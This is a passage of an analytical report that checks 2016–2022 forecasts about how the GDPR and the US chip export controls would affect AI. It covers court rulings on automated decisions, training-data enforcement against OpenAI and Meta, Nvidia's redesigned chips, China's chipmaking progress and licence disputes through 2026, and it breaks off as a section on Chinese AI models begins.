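Article 17 lets people have their data erased in some circumstances, for example after they withdraw consent. The principle of purpose limitation bars a company from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. The law accepts six legal bases for processing personal data. The main candidates for a company that trains models are the person's consent, a contract with the person, and the company's own *legitimate interests*. Relying on legitimate interests requires no permission from the person, but the company must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that the person's rights do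 not outweigh its interests.

### The predictions

In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) wrote that GDPR would "effectively create" a right to ask why an algorithm had reached a decision. They thought Article 22 could prohibit many algorithms then in use for credit, insurance, advertising and recommendations, and that companies might have to overhaul standard techniques. They called these good problems to have.

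According to Data Science Central, Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, tweeted that from 25 May 2018 the EU would require algorithms to explain their output, "making deep learning illegal". He assumed that the law required an explanation and that nobody could explain a deep neural network, whose output depends on millions of learned numbers. Synced's *Will New EU Regulations Starve Data-Hungry Deep Learning Models?* (2018) reports a reply from Thomas Dinsmore of the software company Cloudera that a duty to explain decisions need not affect how data scientists train their models. Synced predicted more accurately than most that the law would affect data collection but would not outlaw deep learning.

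Two months before the GDPR began to apply, Wallace and Castro (2018) published the most detailed pessimistic forecast, *The Impact of the EU's New Data Protection Regulation on AI*. Their think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, later put the cost of the AI Act at €31 billion. They predicted nine effects, eight of them harmful. They argued that human review of decisions would raise labour costs, having to explain decisions would force companies to use less accurate models, erasing personal data could break AI systems, and limits on reusing data would stop companies from experimenting. Without amendments, they warned, the GDPR would "all but consign Europe to second-tier status" in AI.

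Other scholars doubted that the right to an explanation existed. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi distinguished between explaining how a system works and explaining a particular decision. A lender can describe in advance which data its model uses, but it can explain a customer's score only after calculating it. The three scholars argued that the GDPR guaranteed only a right to the general description, which they called a "right to be informed". An earlier draft of the law had included a right to have specific decisions explained, but legislators had apparently left it out on purpose. In a blog post reprinted in KDnuggets' *Will GDPR Make Machine Learning Illegal?* (2018), Wachter allowed that courts might create such a right later.

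Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that no single GDPR provision was called a "right to explanation", but that the right was not "illusory" because Articles 13 to 15 already contained it. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, feared that the search for such a right might be "at best distracting".

### The right to an explanation

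A dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month settled the main question. An Austrian phone company turned a customer down because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-information company, had rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the information she received suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not told her enough, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice.

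In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced. A company cannot satisfy this right by handing over an algorithm or describing every step, since neither is concise or easy to understand. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

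The Court found a right to an explanation in the words "meaningful information" and used recital 71 only to interpret them. Goodman and Flaxman were therefore correct that the right exists, but Selbst and Powles had the better legal argument. Wachter and colleagues were wrong that people were entitled to learn only how a system works in general.

Wachter's proposed remedy did better than her prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) suggested telling people what would have changed the outcome. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it refused her because she earned £30,000 and would have approved her at £45,000. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) makes much the same recommendation, that companies could tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.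 A lender can work this out by running its model again with other incomes, even if nobody understands how the model works internally. This removes most of the conflict between explanation and deep learning that Domingos, Wallace and Castro expected.

Explanations of this kind can still mislead. If the model would also have approved the applicant had she lived in another district, a lender that mentions only her income is telling the truth but hiding that it penalises her neighbourhood. The Court did not decide which changes a company has to mention, so there will probably be more cases.

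### Human review

Wallace and Castro called the right to human review "essentially a tax on AI systems". They predicted that, in response, companies would either use simpler models and less data or give up AI.

The CJEU (2023) interpreted Article 22 more broadly than credit agencies had argued, ruling that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on the score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the scores to banks. SCHUFA argued that Article 22 did not apply to it because the banks made the decisions, but a German court found that banks refused applicants with low scores in almost all cases. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, people could get an explanation from neither company, since the agency would have made no decision and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated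 the score.

The Court also read Article 22 as a ban, which applies even if nobody objects, rather than as a right to object. This settled an ambiguity that Wachter and colleagues had pointed out. *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) describes the case as the Court's first opportunity to interpret the article. The GDPR had by then applied for five and a half years.

The ruling did not end credit scoring, because the three exceptions remain. Nobody seems to have measured how many people ask for human review or what it costs, but the cost may be low. In a hypothetical example, a lender makes 100,000 automated decisions a year and refuses 20,000 applicants. If 2% of those refused ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour at €40 an hour, the lender spends €8,000 a year, or 8 cents per decision. Reviewing every decision would cost €2 million a year. Wallace and Castro sometimes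 wrote as if the law required something closer to reviewing every decision.

The general prediction that companies would avoid AI or complex models because of GDPR was wrong. The share of EU companies using AI reached 20% in 2025, and many of them use far more complex models than anyone had in 2018. Some banks or insurers may still have avoided automating particular decisions, which would not show up in a figure for all companies.

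### Erasure and reuse

Wallace and Castro's argument about erasure rested partly on a technical mistake. They wrote that systems using unsupervised learning must "remember" all their training data. Some methods look up stored examples, but a neural network normally keeps only its learned parameters, so a developer can delete a training record and the model will work as before. A problem arises only if the developer has to retrain the model without the record. Even then, as Wallace and Castro acknowledged, one experiment found that removing a single random record made no significant difference.

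Erasure requests under GDPR caused more worry when they came from groups of people than from individuals. If a credit model had learned from a few people that a rare combination of traits meant low risk, and several of them had their data erased, a retrained model might wrongly reject similar applicants. This is possible in principle, but no commercial model seems to have failed because of erasure requests.

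Erasure is difficult mainly because a model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them. Deleting the original record does not stop a chatbot from giving out a phone number it has memorised. Developers can block particular answers more easily than they can change what a model has learned. In negotiations with Italy's regulator in 2023, OpenAI agreed to let people have inaccurate statements about them erased, but said it was not yet technically able to correct those statements.

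Wallace and Castro expected that companies would have to ask for consent again before using data for a new purpose. Their example was the Royal Free Hospital in London, which had used the records of 1.6 million patients to test a tool for detecting kidney injuries. Britain's regulator told the hospital to establish a proper legal basis, which did not have to be consent, but Wallace and Castro wrote that it had forced the hospital to seek the patients' consent. They made the same mistake about AI in general, assuming that most commercial uses would rely on consent or a contract. They only briefly mentioned legitimate interests, the legal basis that developers of general models came to depend on, and gave fraud prevention as the example.

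### The conflict over training data

In 2018 a typical machine-learning system was trained on data about a company's customers, so forecasters concentrated on the company's decisions about them. Large language models are trained on text written by and about millions of people who have never dealt with the developer. The developer has no contract with them and no practical way to ask for their consent. The GDPR protects their data even if it is already public.

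The law professor Lilian Edwards came close to foreseeing the problem. On the day GDPR began to apply, Meyer (2018), in *AI Has a Big Privacy Problem*, quoted her as saying that big data was "completely opposed to the basis of data protection". But she was describing a general tension and did not predict that developers would copy much of the public web.

Regulators had acted against scraping before ChatGPT was released. In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined Clearview AI €20 million for collecting photographs from the web to build a face-recognition tool. But Clearview's aim was to identify people, and most developers of language models have no interest in particular individuals.

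The first major case against a general model was brought against ChatGPT by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) traces the investigation to press reports about technical problems with ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. Ten days later, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later. In exchange, OpenAI made its privacy policy more visible and gave Europeans a form to keep their data out of training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

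In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a public information campaign. Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024) quotes the finding that the company had used people's data for training "without having an adequate legal basis".

The Tribunale di Roma (2026), which heard OpenAI's challenge, annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, a year after suspending it. The full reasoning was published in May. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), the court decided only a point about jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had established its European headquarters in Ireland during the investigation, so the lead had passed to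 Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which appeared the day after the ruling and before the full reasoning, had reported that the ruling overturned the substance of the decision.

The annulment therefore leaves open whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training. The Garante has taken its decision off its website, where it describes the removal as temporary. It has since fined other chatbot companies. In July 2026 it fined the operator of Character.AI €158,000 over its privacy notice, late paperwork and weak protection of children, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. The report mentions no finding about training data.

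In May 2024 Meta told European users that it would train AI on their public posts from 26 June unless they objected, citing its legitimate interests as the legal basis. The campaign group noyb complained to authorities in 11 countries, and on 14 June Meta paused the plan at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission. On 23 May 2025 a court in Cologne rejected a consumer organisation's urgent application to stop the training, and Meta, which had simplified its objection form, began four days later. The court made only a preliminary assessment, but no later ruling seems to have halted the training.

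People had written many of these posts years earlier for friends or followers, so Meta's use of them was an unusually clear case of reusing data for a new purpose. Meta did this without asking for consent, but only after an 11-month delay, so Wallace and Castro were right that reuse would be legally difficult.

**The regulators' opinion.** In December 2024, during Meta's pause, the European Data Protection Board responded to a request from Ireland with an opinion that gave developers their first common guidance on these questions. The board, which consists mainly of the heads of the national authorities, accepted that legitimate interests can justify training, provided the developer passes the three-part test in each case. The balance depends partly on what people could reasonably expect and on safeguards such as an easy way to object.

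The board also rejected the argument that a trained model never contains personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting anyone's data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority may fine the developer, restrict the model's use or, in serious cases, order its deletion. That power is a far greater threat to developers than individual erasure requests, but no European authority seems to have used it against a major general-purpose model.

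The opinion did not resolve the problem of sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation, which developers cannot process on the basis of a legitimate interest alone. Goodman and Flaxman foresaw part of this problem in 2016. They argued that rules covering only data that stated such facts directly would achieve little, because a postcode can reveal a person's ethnicity, but that nobody could comply with rules covering everything correlated with such facts. In 2022 the Court of Justice moved towards the broader reading when it ruled that the name of someone's spouse can count as sensitive because it may reveal sexual orientation. On that reading, any large collection of web pages contains a great deal of sensitive data, and a developer cannot find all of it.

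### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR for AI. According to its staff document, developers could rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI unless another law explicitly requires consent. The Digital Markets Act, for example, requires the largest platforms to get consent for some uses of data. The change would mainly add certainty, because the data protection board had already accepted legitimate interests as a possible basis and companies would still have to weigh those interests against people's rights.

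The proposed exception for sensitive data would change more. It would cover sensitive data that remains in a training set or model against the developer's wishes. The developer would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data and remove any it found. If the developer could not reasonably remove the data, it would have to keep the data out of the model's answers.

The Commission also wants to specify when data stops being personal. Its document lists uncertainty about anonymisation among the most pressing problems that industry has raised. Wallace and Castro had also predicted that vague standards would discourage companies from anonymising data. Industry complaints confirm that the uncertainty exists, but they don't measure how much useful data it kept out of AI systems.

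These changes are in a different bill from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July 2026. There is no sign that the Parliament and the Council had adopted the GDPR bill by early December 2026. Most member states had supported only targeted amendments beforehand. For now, developers still depend on the board's opinion and on how each authority applies it.

### Scoring the predictions

| Prediction | Made by | Score | Reason |
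|---|---|---|---|
| People can have automated decisions explained | Goodman and Flaxman; Selbst and Powles | Right but late | The Court of Justice confirmed it in 2025 |
| People can learn only how a system works in general | Wachter and colleagues | Wrong | The right also covers the result |
| Deep learning becomes illegal | Domingos | Wrong | Companies can explain a result without opening the model |
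| Human review makes companies simplify or abandon AI | Wallace and Castro | Wrong | AI use grew and models became more complex |
| Erasure requests damage AI systems | Wallace and Castro | Wrong | No known case; models rarely need the original records |
| Each new use of data requires consent | Wallace and Castro | Wrong | Meta relied on legitimate interests |
| Limits on reuse obstruct AI projects | Wallace and Castro | Right but late | Meta paused for 11 months in 2024–25 |
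| Vague rules on anonymous data cause uncertainty | Wallace and Castro | Right | Industry still complained of it in 2025 |

The table leaves out the prediction that Europe would become second-tier in AI, because nobody has estimated how European AI would have developed without the GDPR. Some scores could change. If a higher court ruled that Meta needed consent, Wallace and Castro's prediction about consent would count as right but late instead of wrong.

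None of the forecasters said when a court would confirm their reading of the law, and the delay mattered in practice. A lender that replaced an accurate model with a simpler one in 2018 because it expected to have to explain every refusal would have made worse lending decisions for almost seven years before the Court of Justice confirmed that duty. It would then have learned that it could probably have kept the original model.

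## How chip supply and chip sales responded to export controls

The US chip controls of October 2022 were easier to interpret than the GDPR, so forecasters argued less about what the rules meant for AI and concentrated on how China and its suppliers would react. Most expected China to lose access to the best AI chips and the ability to make advanced ones, and expected American suppliers to lose billions of dollars in sales. China did lose legal access to the best chips, but within a year a Chinese factory was making 7-nanometre chips for a popular phone. Sales of chipmaking equipment to China rose, though forecasters had expected them to fall. By late 2026 the Chinese government was holding back an American chip that the US government had approved for export.

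### How the limits work

The 2022 rule set two tests for chips, and exporters needed a licence only for a chip that met both. The first was whether the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, reached 4,800. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the equivalent limit of 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. The second test was whether the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so this test covered data-centre chips but not those in game consoles.

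The limits on equipment depend on what a factory makes. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process with a length in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean newer processes that fit more transistors into the same area. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), exporters need a licence to supply a factory in China that makes advanced processors at 16 or 14 nm or below, or memory chips beyond comparable limits. The bureau presumes it will deny licences for Chinese-owned factories and decides case by case for those owned by multinationals. It gave the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix one-year licences within a week.

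The rule also covers many foreign products made with American technology. A factory in Taiwan therefore needs an American licence to make a controlled chip for a Chinese customer.

### The forecasts of 2022

The bureau said the rules would restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced chips, but did not say by how much or by when. Outside analysts made stronger predictions. CSIS described a policy of "strangling with an intent to kill", and wrote that the United States was trying to put the 14 nm production line of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, out of business. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, predicted that China would be unable to buy or independently produce chips for high-performance computing. Analysts quoted in *U.S. Chip Sanctions "Put Temporary Checkmate on China"* (Patterson, 2022) expected the controls to set Chinese chipmakers back "by generations".

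Others expected China to adapt. Experts quoted in Reuters' *China faces its "Sputnik" moment as US export curbs deal a blow* (2022) thought Chinese chipmakers would try creative engineering and develop their own approach, even if the result never made commercial sense. Experts in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, predicted that the controls would have little additional impact.

CSIS also described an argument critics made in September 2022, when the government first restricted sales by Nvidia and AMD. The critics said Chinese companies would shift their spending from American chips to Chinese designers, who had lacked the customers they needed to catch up. CSIS called this reasoning sound but expected the limits on equipment and design software to stop Chinese designers from getting their chips made. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether Chinese factories could produce advanced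 chips in quantity.

The forecasts of lost sales were more precise.

| Forecast | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, China sales that might need a licence | About $400 million | One quarter of 2022 |
| Applied Materials, net loss | $1.5–2 billion | Fiscal 2023 |
| Lam Research, loss | $2–2.5 billion | 2023 |
| Rhodium Group, loss to US equipment makers | $1.4–3 billion | Each year |

Nvidia said in a filing, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*, that its outlook for the quarter included about $400 million in potential sales to China that the new licence requirement might affect. That was about 7% of the $5.9 billion in revenue it expected for the quarter. Fortune (2022) reported that the company could lose up to $400 million, but Nvidia had estimated only the sales at risk.

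The equipment maker Applied Materials expected to lose up to $2.5 billion and hoped to recover $500 million to $1 billion of it through licences and other measures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Applied Materials*. Applied Materials and Lam, whose estimate comes from MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, together expected to lose at least $3.5 billion. That is more than the top of the range that Rhodium Group's *Freeze-in-Place* gave for all American equipment makers.

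The method behind Rhodium's low figure probably explains part of the difference. Rhodium Group's *Appendix Freeze in Place* (2022) assumes that equipment makers would lose about 9% of their Chinese revenue because advanced Chinese-owned factories had about 9% of the country's production capacity. But advanced factories buy more expensive machines, and new factories buy more machines. When Rhodium instead used those factories' expected spending on equipment in 2023, its estimate doubled to $2.8 billion. The companies also knew their own order books. But shareholders can sue a company that understates an expected loss, so the companies' estimates may have been somewhat high.

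### Stockpiles and redesigned chips

Chinese companies began stockpiling before the rule existed. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* reports that Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company already under American restrictions, had built up several years' supply of American chips. Chinese chipmakers were also buying equipment far faster than expected demand could explain. In August 2023, as tighter limits approached, the Financial Times reported that four of China's largest internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. Stockpiles delay the effect of a control, so an evaluator who checks after a year may find no shortage even if one is coming. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, most likely around 140,000.

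Nvidia's main response was to try to sell Chinese customers products that needed no licence, a plan it had already announced in the filing that mentioned the $400 million. The table shows the main chips involved and their scores from the first test.

| Nvidia chip | Score | Link speed, gigabytes a second | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence required from August 2022 |
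| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence required until October 2023 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No licence required until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence required until April 2025 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

In November 2022 Nvidia introduced the A800, which matched the A100 at arithmetic but had slower links to other chips. The much faster H800, sold in China from March 2023, was a version of the newer H100 with slower links. It could do more than three times as much arithmetic as the limit allowed, but it needed no licence because its links were below the speed threshold. Nvidia legally sold both chips in China until October 2023, although CSIS had written in October 2022 that nobody could sell high-end AI chips there any longer.

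In October 2023 officials replaced the link-speed test with new limits on a chip's score and on its score per unit of area, which made it harder to avoid the rule by combining many small chips. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) called the package more ambitious than the original controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose score was just below one of the new limits, 2,400. The H20 was weak for training models, but its memory was faster than the H100's, and memory speed matters a great deal when a finished model answers questions. Officials did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, so each round of redesigns gave Nvidia about a year or more of sales.

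### Huawei's phone

The first effects on Chinese factories fit the pessimistic forecasts. According to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, the memory maker YMTC was laying off 10% of its staff, and SMIC warned in February 2023 that a new $7.6 billion plant might start mass production one or two quarters late because it could not get key equipment.

In August 2023, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a main processor that SMIC had made using a 7 nm process. That process was at least one generation more advanced than the production line CSIS had expected the controls to close. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, called it "disturbing".

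SMIC made the chip with foreign lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits with light. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can draw the finest lines in one pass. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Netherlands has not let it export them to China. SMIC used ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines, which need several passes to print the finest layers. This takes longer and spoils more chips. ChinaTalk's *A Bombshell For U.S.-China Tech Relations* had noted that SMIC might already have produced small runs of 7 nm chips before the controls, so the surprise was that it could make enough for a mass-market phone.

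The phone therefore contradicts the forecast that Chinese chipmakers would fall back by generations, but not the narrower forecast from DIGITIMES that China could not make such chips independently. In October 2023 Burn Lin, a former vice-president of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, predicted that SMIC could reach 5 nm with the same equipment. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a newer Huawei phone and found that SMIC had improved its process but still could not match the transistor density of TSMC's 5 nm process, which had been in mass production since 2020.

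### Equipment purchases

Rhodium Group assumed as its baseline that spending on chipmaking equipment in China would fall from $24.3 billion in 2021 to $15.4 billion in 2023. SEMI, the industry association that supplied much of Rhodium's data, later counted $36.6 billion for 2023. SEMI's count for 2021 was about a fifth higher than Rhodium's, but raising the forecast by a fifth still gives less than $19 billion, about half of SEMI's figure for 2023.

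Sales then rose further. SEAJ (2026), Japan's equipment industry association, reports sales to China of $49.6 billion in 2024 and $49.3 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure was 37% of the world total. These figures include purchases by foreign-owned factories in China.

Some of the growth was a response to the controls. Chinese chipmakers expected tighter limits and bought early, and the Netherlands and Japan did not introduce their own limits until 2023. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and another Dutch equipment maker, ASM, said that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought and would probably buy less soon. But sales hardly fell in 2025, so early buying probably does not explain all of the growth. China was also building many factories for older kinds of chips, which the controls mostly allow.

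### AI chips made in China

A factory's *yield* is the share of its chips that work. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that SMIC's 7 nm capacity was approaching 20,000 wafers a month, and that this was enough for millions of AI chips even at a 50% yield. A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a factory makes chips, and one holds roughly 80 of the large dies (individual pieces of silicon) that AI chips need. The arithmetic gives

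20,000 wafers × 12 months × 80 dies × 50% ≈ 9.6 million dies a year

Huawei's actual output has been much lower. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler was defending the controls and had reason to prefer a low number, but Huawei's own plans also fell far short of millions. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company intended to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs, its leading AI chip, in 2026.

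Output fell short of capacity for several reasons. Phone processors compete for the same wafers, and each 910C contains two dies. Yields were also below 50%. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield had reached nearly 40%, up from about 20% a year earlier. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. The United States restricted exports of this memory to China in December 2024, when no Chinese company was making the most advanced kind in quantity. SemiAnalysis thought CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, was getting close to making its own.

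TechInsights found that some of Huawei's AI chips contain dies made by Taiwan's TSMC, so counts of Chinese-branded chips sold overstate what China's SMIC can produce.

The research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers would have about half of China's AI chip market in 2026. CSIS had cited an estimate that Nvidia alone had 95% in 2022. Nobody has full-year figures for 2026 yet, but the projected shift toward Chinese suppliers seems right. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, wrote in August that Chinese-made chips had cornered the market. The share depends on whether analysts count chips or their value, and on whether they include chips that Chinese companies use in data centres abroad.

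Market share is also a poor measure of self-sufficiency when imports are restricted. Suppose China buys 900,000 foreign chips and 100,000 domestic ones in one year. If foreign purchases fall to 100,000 the next year and domestic output stays the same, the domestic share rises from 10% to 50%, even though China gets 80% fewer new chips in total.

### What the controls cost American sellers

In November 2022, Nvidia reported that sales of alternative products to China had largely offset the effect of the restrictions that quarter, so it did not lose most of the $400 million. Equipment makers also did better than they had feared. Applied Materials (2022) estimated that the new rule would cost it about $400 million in the quarter ending that October, and cut its revenue forecast from $6.65 billion to $6.4 billion. It then reported $6.75 billion. It expected the rule to cost it $1.5 billion to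 $2 billion in fiscal 2023, but its revenue rose that year from $25.8 billion to $26.5 billion.

CSIS found in 2024 that the combined Chinese revenue of the three largest American equipment makers had grown faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year since 2016. The companies might have sold even more without the controls, but unexpected demand from China outweighed any sales they lost.

Nvidia's results show how much an estimate of losses from export controls depends on what one assumes would have happened without them. The figures for China include Hong Kong, except in the last row, which counts only the data-centre chips Nvidia sold under licence.

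| Period | Sales to China | Total revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2022 | $7.1 billion | $26.9 billion | 26% |
| Year to January 2023 | $5.8 billion | $27.0 billion | 21% |
| Year to January 2024 | $10.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 17% |
| Year to January 2025 | $17.1 billion | $130.5 billion | 13% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | $2.4 billion | $115.8 billion | 2% |

The $2.4 billion comes from AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), and the total for that quarter from Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia's sales to China more than doubled between the first year and the fourth, so comparing those two years shows no loss. If China had kept its 26% share and sales elsewhere had been the same, Nvidia would have sold about $40 billion there in the year to January 2025, or $23 billion more than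 it did. This probably overestimates the loss. Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand in those years, so many of the chips it could not sell to China went to other customers.

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined American companies whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. The affected suppliers' share prices fell relative to what the market would normally have implied, a combined loss of $130 billion in market value. Their profits, bank borrowing and employment also fell. The study covers controls on particular Chinese customers over several years, so its total is not an estimate of the cost of the October 2022 rule. The fall in share prices also reflects the damage investors expected, and in 2022 the published forecasts for equipment makers were too pessimistic.

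### Licences refused, granted and unused

The US licence requirement for the H20 chip, imposed in April 2025, cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. The US government reversed its position in July, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025.

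In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China, and in January 2026 the bureau began considering applications one by one. Under the arrangement, the United States collects a 25% tariff when the chips pass through the country on their way to China. The H200's score is more than three times the limit officials set in 2022.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives the first detailed figures. Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the bureau approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. In 2022 the bureau's head said he aimed to keep sensitive technology away from China's military.

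Few of these chips seem to have reached China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". Triolo wrote that the government had approved no H200 exports by late February, so the earliest approvals may have been for other chips. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible even though more buyers had licences.

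By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. It approved the first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August, and required companies to keep most of the chips the US allowed them to buy outside the mainland. Citing Reuters, AsiaOne reported in November that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while about 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. The $2.4 billion that Nvidia sold in the quarter to October can't include most of the chips held in Hong Kong, because 600,000 chips for $2.4 billion would be about $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, but didn't explain why. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, notes that Nvidia left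 such sales out of its next forecast.

Two days later, a new US rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but restricted data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence to supply controlled chips to any data centre that they know will give such companies more computing power than the equivalent of about 760 H200s. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to stop companies from using remote access to avoid the export limits. Chinese companies that keep their H200s abroad to satisfy the Chinese government may now need US permission to use them there.

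None of the 2022 forecasts described above anticipated that the United States would approve a chip this powerful and China would reject most of the supply. Rhodium Group came closest. It expected China to sideline American suppliers gradually, and in May 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from the American memory maker Micron. But Rhodium also thought China had few ways to retaliate and that restricting rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need, would mostly hurt China. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, then suspended them weeks later in a deal under which the United States suspended an expansion of its own export controls.

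### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Chinese leaders and companies became more determined to replace American technology. In April 2018 the United States cut the telecoms company ZTE off from American chips, which Chinese leaders treated as a turning point. In 2019 YMTC began removing American technology from its factories, and more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on this full-time. No significant American controls applied to YMTC then, so the fear of controls was enough to start the work.

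China's goal of self-sufficiency in semiconductors predates the export controls. It appeared in a 2006 plan, and a government roadmap of September 2015 set targets for it. Chinese suppliers were to provide half the equipment for 90 to 32 nm processes by 2020 and 30% of the equipment for 20 to 14 nm processes by 2025. The roadmap also called for a Chinese EUV machine by 2030. Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the October 2022 rule.

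Research spending by China's listed equipment makers grew very quickly both before and after the controls, but somewhat more slowly after 2021. CSIS suggests that enthusiasm was already near its peak by then and that the controls made foreign help harder to get. It also suggests that stockpiling of foreign machines may have temporarily taken customers from Chinese suppliers. Huawei's equipment subsidiaries do not publish their spending, so the real slowdown may have been smaller or nonexistent.

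CSIS also compares industries. China came to dominate solar panels and the machines that make them without any American export controls, and its electric car industry grew with help from Tesla. A 2024 review by the research firm Bernstein found that China would probably beat its 2015 targets for designing and manufacturing chips but might miss those for equipment and materials. Technical difficulty predicted progress better than the severity of the controls did. This comparison is a useful but weak test of the claim that controls cause self-sufficiency, because American officials chose to control the technologies that China found hardest to copy. Progress in those fields might have been even slower without the extra motive the controls gave China.

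China remains far from its goal in chipmaking equipment. Chinese suppliers provided 9.6% of the equipment that customers in China bought in 2023 according to CSIS, or about 15% according to Bernstein, and almost all of it was for older processes. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine that could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028.

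The case that the controls sped up substitution is stronger for AI chips. Nvidia had nearly the whole Chinese market in 2022, and its customers had little reason to rewrite their software for a weaker Chinese chip. The controls gave them a reason to switch, as critics had predicted in September 2022. China's own import limits have since given them another, though it is unclear whether China would have imposed those limits if the United States had never restricted the chips.

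## Whether export controls held back Chinese AI models

American officials restricted chip exports to limit what China could do with AI, so the quality of Chinese models is a better test of the controls than the number of chips sold. China has roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power, far less than the United States. Yet its best models have trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, and the gap has not clearly grown. The gap would probably be smaller without the controls, but nobody has measured by how much.

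### Three different predictions

The claim that export controls would hold China back can mean that China would have less compute, that its models would fall further behind, or that the United States would gain a lasting strategic lead.

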